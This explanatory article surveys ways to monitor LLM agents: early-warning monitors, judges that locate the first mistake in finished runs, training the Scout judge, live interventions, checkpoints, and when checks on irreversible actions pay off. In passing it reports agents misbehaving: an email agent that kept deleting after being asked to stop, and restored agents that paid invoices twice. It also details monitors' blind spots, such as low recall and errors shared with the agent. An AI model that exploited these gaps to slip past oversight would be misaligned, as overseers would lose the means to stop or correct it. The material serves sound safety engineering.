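An agent can go wrong even when its data is sound and its tools work. When GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder, no check on incoming data would have caught the mistake. A monitor would have had to read the agent's steps and notice that they relied on an unsupported assumption. Most monitors of this kind are language models. Some review a run as it happens, and others review it afterward.

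### Alarms during a run

Zhao and colleagues, who published the website run, tested how often a monitor would catch such failures in time. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already reached lock-in, the point after which the agent never recovered. The test used 2,659 partial runs taken from 300 failed runs and 300 successful runs.

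The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of failures when given just the task's name and 28.8% when also given the task's core requirements. The median lead time was zero, so a typical alarm came no earlier than lock-in. Only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures set off an alarm before that point.

The requirements helped far more with some failures than with others:

| Cause of the failure | Recall with the task's name only | Recall with its requirements |
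|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of knowledge or skill | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |

An obstacle tends to produce an error message, which a monitor can recognise without knowing much about the task. But a run that ignores a requirement looks fine to a monitor that hasn't seen the requirement. The monitor should get the requirements from the user's original request, because the agent's summary may have left out the one the agent is breaking.

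An alarm at lock-in comes too late to rescue the run, but stopping there can still save computation, since most failed runs continued well past that point. The 82% may slightly understate the monitor's usefulness, because Zhao and colleagues scored each alarm against lock-in rather than the final outcome. An early warning in a run that later failed therefore counted as an error.

Half the runs in this test had failed, which is much more than most companies would tolerate in daily use. On early parts of successful runs, the monitor raised false alarms 2% to 3% of the time. Suppose these figures held for whole runs, with 28.8% recall and 2.5% false alarms. Among 1,000 runs of which 100 fail, the monitor would catch 29 failures, miss 71 and raise about 22 false alarms. The mix of real and false alarms depends heavily on how often the agent fails:

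| Failures per 1,000 runs | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 144 | 356 | 12 | 92% |
| 100 | 29 | 71 | 22 | 56% |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 25 | 10% |

As an agent becomes more reliable, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. Checking each run repeatedly would produce even more false alarms unless the monitor used a sequential test.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

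Other monitors have much better published scores, often an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that a monitor can score this well by recognising hard tasks rather than failing runs.

In one example, the same agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the run, and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. But it gives every attempt at the same task the same score, so its AUROC within each task is 0.50, no better than guessing.

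The AUROC over all runs is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = *w* × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC across tasks)

Here *w* is the share of comparisons between a failed and a successful run that involve the same agent and the same task. It is 18% in the two-task example but was below 0.07% in the large collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, so the pooled score barely measures whether a monitor can tell a failing attempt from a successful one.

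The difference was large in 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models:

| What the predictor saw | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only how often other attempts at the task failed | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score within tasks stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from 2 to 20 turns.

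Monitors' low early scores are partly unavoidable, because a monitor can't detect a mistake the agent hasn't made yet. In the terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues labelled, the median decisive error came at step 7, so after five steps many of the runs that would fail hadn't yet reached that error. Low early scores therefore don't prove that monitors overlook mistakes.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many tasks an agent solved. They simulated monitors of different quality and found that stopping runs after five turns increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. Spending the budget on tasks that looked easier worked better than stopping runs. These thresholds apply when the goal is to save computation, and a company that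 mainly wants to prevent a wrongful payment could accept a less accurate monitor.

According to the same paper, however, the early-stopping system EarlyEval cut execution steps by 13% to 26%, and another, FailFast–RestartSmart, cut tokens by 14.6% to 20.4% with 5% false alarms. A system can achieve such savings by giving up on hard tasks, even if it can't predict which attempt at a given task will fail. The developers of FailFast–RestartSmart tried to avoid this by including pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task in its training.

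The choice of training labels affects what a monitor can learn. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor trained on final outcomes, which are easy to collect. But two runs can share the same opening steps before one succeeds and the other fails, so outcome labels can mark identical steps as both good and bad. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead uses the first critical error that the agent never corrected to separate sound partial runs from failing ones. *AgentForesight* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to decide at each step whether to let the run continue or raise an alarm, using pairs of neighbouring partial runs, one ending just before the decisive error and one just after it. The paper reports that the model outperformed much larger ones, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by up to 19.9%. Labels based on errors are more informative than outcome labels, but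 somebody has to locate the error first.

### Judges of finished runs

A judge that reads a finished run has an easier task, because it can see how every decision turned out. Rahman and colleagues built the TRAVERSE benchmark to measure how well judges do this. It contains 1,423 of their labelled runs: 600 on software repair, 721 on terminal tasks and 102 on biological data. Each judge had to identify the first mistake in a run or report that there was none.

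None of the six frontier models found the exact first mistake in more than a third of the flawed software or terminal runs. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published precision and recall:

| Judge | First mistake found, software | First mistake found, terminal | Recall / false alarms, software | Recall / false alarms, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 71% / 48% | 97% / 70% |
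| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62% / 34% | 93% / 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 32% / 17% | 92% / 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82% / 55% | 98% / 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66% / 39% | 92% / 72% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 74% / 54% | 84% / 62% |

The judges often picked a step close to the first mistake. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of it in 48.7% of the flawed software runs, which would help an engineer searching a log by hand. Judges did better on the biological analyses, where the best one found 63.2% of first mistakes, but those runs were much shorter and only 38 of them contained a mistake.

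Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is far easier than locating it. They base this on the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, which reached 88% on terminal runs. But a judge that flagged every terminal run would score 86%, because 541 of the 721 runs contained a mistake. On software runs, flagging everything would score 68%, and five of the six judges scored lower. The false-alarm rates give a better idea of how these judges would work in practice. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most cautious of the six, flagged about half of the terminal runs that contained no mistakes.

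Newer models may do better, as they have on the Who&When benchmark. Part of the difficulty may also come from the labels, because human annotators don't always agree on which step was the first mistake.

### Scout

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own judge, Scout, from an open model with 4 billion parameters. They started with runs in which annotators had marked every step as correct or incorrect. They gave these labels to another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to explain, and kept only the explanations whose verdicts matched the labels exactly. They first trained Scout to imitate the explanations for 1,904 runs. Scout then wrote its own analyses of the same runs, four at a time, and reinforcement learning favoured those with higher rewards.

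The reward was difficult to design because most steps are correct. If only a perfect analysis earned a reward, Scout would almost never receive one on a long run. Averaging two recalls, the share of correct steps that Scout passes and the share of wrong steps that it flags, has a different problem. Consider a 30-step run with three wrong steps:

| Scout's analysis | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps flagged | Average | Product |
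|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every step | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flags 1 wrong step and 10 correct ones | 63% | 33% | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Flags 2 wrong steps and 3 correct ones | 89% | 67% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

When the reward is the average of the two recalls, Scout gets a higher reward by passing everything than by making a poor attempt to find the mistakes. Multiplying the recalls removes this incentive, because passing everything and flagging everything both get a reward of zero.

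With the product alone as the reward, all four analyses score zero if none finds a real mistake, and Scout can't learn which was best. The final reward on a flawed run is therefore 0.7 times the product, plus 0.3 if the overall verdict is right. On a sound run, the first term counts only if Scout passes every step.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located mistakes better than the frontier judges. They also used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight of the benchmark's 89 tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose, the rate was 84.3%. Most of Scout's training runs were also terminal work, which probably helped. On SWE-bench Verified, success rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, but the best single agent in the comparison already reached 76.8%.

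Choosing among finished runs differs from stopping a live one. Choosing requires several complete attempts, five per task on Terminal-Bench, each in its own disposable copy of the environment. Scout has access to how each attempt ended and only has to rank them, so it can misjudge individual steps and still choose well. An agent that sends real emails can't make five attempts and keep the best. To stop such an agent in time, a monitor has to judge a single attempt from its first few steps.

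### Controls that might have helped

A judge model is one of several possible controls. For each of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues recorded which controls could have detected the error and acted on it. Several controls could apply to the same run, and the last column counts the runs in which each control was the most direct remedy.

| Control | Failed runs it would have reached | Most direct remedy |
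|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% | 11 runs |
| Task contract that fixes the goal and limits at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule that stops stalled or repetitive runs | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
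| Rules on permitted actions | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests of the result | 21% | 8 runs |

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the error. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to the agents' shared state.

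A language model made these judgements from old logs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The order also depends on the kind of task. In 92 of the runs, the agents changed nothing in a shared or outside system, so permission rules and human approval could have prevented little harm.

A control that could have seen an error won't necessarily catch it. Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent judge could have seen 74% of the failures, but the working monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested flagged at most 28.8%. The tasks were different, and the monitor saw only part of each run, but the gap is still a good reason to treat the table's percentages as upper limits.

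### Shared blind spots

The judge in that table is independent, but a second language model may not be. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models give the same wrong answers far more often than they would if their errors were independent.

Models can share errors without any attacker or copied training data, because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose an agent and its monitor are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, the monitor would be right on 90% of the questions the agent got wrong. Now suppose that a tenth of the questions are hard, and that each model is wrong on 80% of those and about 2% of the rest. Each is still wrong on 10% overall, but the questions the agent gets wrong are usually hard ones, so the monitor is also wrong on 64% of them and can correct only 36%. Testing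 the monitor on a representative set of questions would not reveal this, because its accuracy would still be 90%.

Three of the five agents in *AgentCheck* gave the same outdated answer to a population question. If one of them had been checking another's work, it would probably have missed the error, though a single question proves little.

A second model can also fail because it reads the same incomplete record as the agent. With only the log of the website run, a monitor could easily repeat the agent's mistake, because the failed `cd` command looks just like a successful one. Printing the current folder would reveal the problem at once, even if the monitor were the same model as the agent. Access to separate evidence may therefore matter more than using a different model. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a verifier with the same information as the worker adds little.

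### Experiments with live interventions

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a monitor interrupts a working agent. They trained a small model to predict failure and let it intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the monitor either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks not seen in training.

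Each cell below shows the agent's success rate alone and then with the best of four versions of the intervention:

| Benchmark | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

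The interventions helped only on the household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed anyway. The test used only 30 GAIA tasks, so the GAIA figures are rough, but MiniMax-M2.1's losses on both question sets are far too large to be noise.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple formula. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

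*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*). In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 household tasks, the intervention rescued about 12% of failures and ruined about 56% of successes, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for the intervention to pay. It failed about 89% of the time, and the formula predicts a gain of roughly 4.5 points. With the same *r* and *d*, an agent that fails 40% of the time would lose about 29 points. The estimate of *d* is shaky because the agent had only about five successes to ruin in each pass through the pilot, but a pilot of this kind is a cheap way to find out whether a monitor will do more harm than good.

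Vasudev and colleagues calculate that even perfect knowledge of which runs would fail could add at most 4 to 8 points with these interventions. A monitor with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than their 0.6-billion-parameter one. Their monitor's score may also overstate its ability to predict failure, because it comes from runs on only 21 tasks, and a monitor can score highly there by recognising which tasks are hard.

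The interventions were crude, because the warning didn't explain what was wrong and undoing the last action doesn't help if the mistake came ten steps earlier. So the study is strong evidence against interrupting an agent without a diagnosis, but much weaker evidence against specific corrections. The source-tracing software that Xie and colleagues added to groups of agents was more successful, but it only had to stop a single false claim, which is easier to trace than a bad plan.

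### After an alarm

A useful response depends on the belief behind the suspicious step. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at step 10 of the website run, when the agent has written several pages into the wrong folder. A sensible harness could respond in four stages:

1. **Pause.** The harness refuses to carry out further actions. Sending the agent a message that asks it to stop is not enough, as Summer Yue found when her email agent kept deleting.
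2. **Re-check the belief.** The agent's next steps depend on the claim "I am inside the repository". The harness has the agent or a separate checker print the current folder and compare it with the repository's location.
3. **Undo.** The agent corrects the claim in its context and notes, then moves the misplaced files. If other steps relied on the claim, it has to check those too.
4. **Hand over.** If the check is inconclusive or the damage can't be undone, a person decides. They need to see the disputed belief, the evidence for and against it, and a list of what the agent has already changed. The full log would take too long to read.

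Agents often skip the second stage and go straight to a new plan. An agent bases its plan on its goal and what it believes about the situation, so if the false belief stays in the context, the new plan will probably depend on it too. GPT-5 could have replanned the website several times and still put every version in the wrong folder.

Detection achieved little by itself in the runs that Wang and colleagues studied. Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a progress ledger that can detect loops, and a problem was flagged in 41% of its failed runs, compared with 25% for the other main system. But none of the responses in either system fully removed the error. In 14 further runs across the sample, an agent expressed doubt, for instance by writing "please verify", but no agent followed it up.

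Checking the state of the environment has worked better, at least in the office-service experiment by Xu, Yin and colleagues. Agents that read back the stored record nearly always corrected their error. However, those agents chose to check on their own, and Kraishan found no clear benefit from instructing agents to check every result.

### Checkpoints and outside effects

Harnesses can make the undo stage easier by saving *checkpoints*, copies of the agent's context and files that it can return to. A checkpoint is useful only if it predates the error, and the most recent one may already contain the false belief. The harness therefore has to keep several and needs a rough estimate of when the error occurred. Since even the best judges seldom find the exact first mistake, it is safer to go back several steps further than the judge's estimate, though the agent will then repeat some good work.

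Restoring a checkpoint can also create errors, because it rewinds the agent but not the rest of the world. Wang and colleagues cite research in which restored agents repeated actions they had already completed, including payments. Suppose an agent pays an invoice at step 30 and the harness then returns the agent to step 25. The agent's context no longer includes the payment, so it pays again.

Conventional software prevents duplicates by attaching a unique key to each request, so the receiving service ignores a second copy. Wang and colleagues point out that this may fail with agents, because the model writes each request anew. The second request might have a different description or split the amount in two, which would change a key calculated from its text. One solution is to derive the key from the invoice number. Another is to record outside effects in a log that the harness never rewinds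 and have the agent read it after every restore.

Some effects can't be undone but can be offset. A refund compensates for a duplicate payment, and a correction can follow a mistaken email, although the recipient has already read the first one.

### Cost, delay and the placement of checks

Monitoring a run takes time and money. Suppose each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens to the log. A monitor that reads the finished log once processes 100,000 tokens. Rereading the whole log every 10 steps raises the total to 550,000, and rereading it after every step raises it to 5.05 million. The agent also processes its growing history at each step, so a monitor of the same size that checked every step would roughly double the bill, although providers often charge less for text a model has recently processed. A smaller monitor, or one that reads only the latest steps and the task's requirements, would be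 cheaper but could miss a contradiction with something much earlier in the run.

A monitor can run alongside the agent without slowing it down, but the agent may take several more steps before an alarm arrives. This delay is acceptable while the agent is reading files or writing a draft, but before an action that can't be undone, the agent has to wait for the monitor's result. It is therefore useful to check the agent regularly, which limits how much work depends on an error, as in the check-interval model, and to require a check just before any irreversible action.

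Mandatory checks can be few if they cover only irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, a monitor with a 2.5% false-alarm rate would raise about 125 false alarms per 5,000 calls if it checked every call, but about one if it checked only the irreversible ones.

Whether a check is worth its cost depends mainly on how much damage the action could do. Let *q* be the chance that the action is wrong, *R* the monitor's recall, *F* its false-alarm rate and *L* the loss from a wrong action. If a check costs *C* and a needless interruption costs *D*, the check pays for itself when

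*qRL* > *C* + (1 − *q*)*FD*

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, and a monitor catches 29% of them but also flags 2.5% of correct actions. If each check costs 10 cents and each interruption costs $20 in staff time, monitoring costs about 60 cents per action, including false alarms. The check is then worthwhile for any action that could lose more than about $205. This monitor would be worth using before a $5,000 payment, even though it misses 71% of wrong actions. But the company would still bear most of the losses, so it would also need limits on what the agent may pay.

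The harness also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Rahman and colleagues found that a pattern search for dangerous commands missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions in their runs. The harm often depends on context that a pattern can't capture. For example, the command that deleted the only copy of an experiment would have been harmless in a directory of temporary files.

A more dependable approach is to change what the agent's tools do. The harness can give the agent a delete tool that moves files to a recycling folder for 30 days, a payment tool that holds each transfer for an hour, and an email tool that keeps each message as a draft until it passes a check. The agent's mistakes then don't immediately cause permanent damage, and a slow monitor or a busy person has time to catch them. This works only if the agent has no other way to take these actions, because an agent with full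 command-line access can delete files without using the delete tool.
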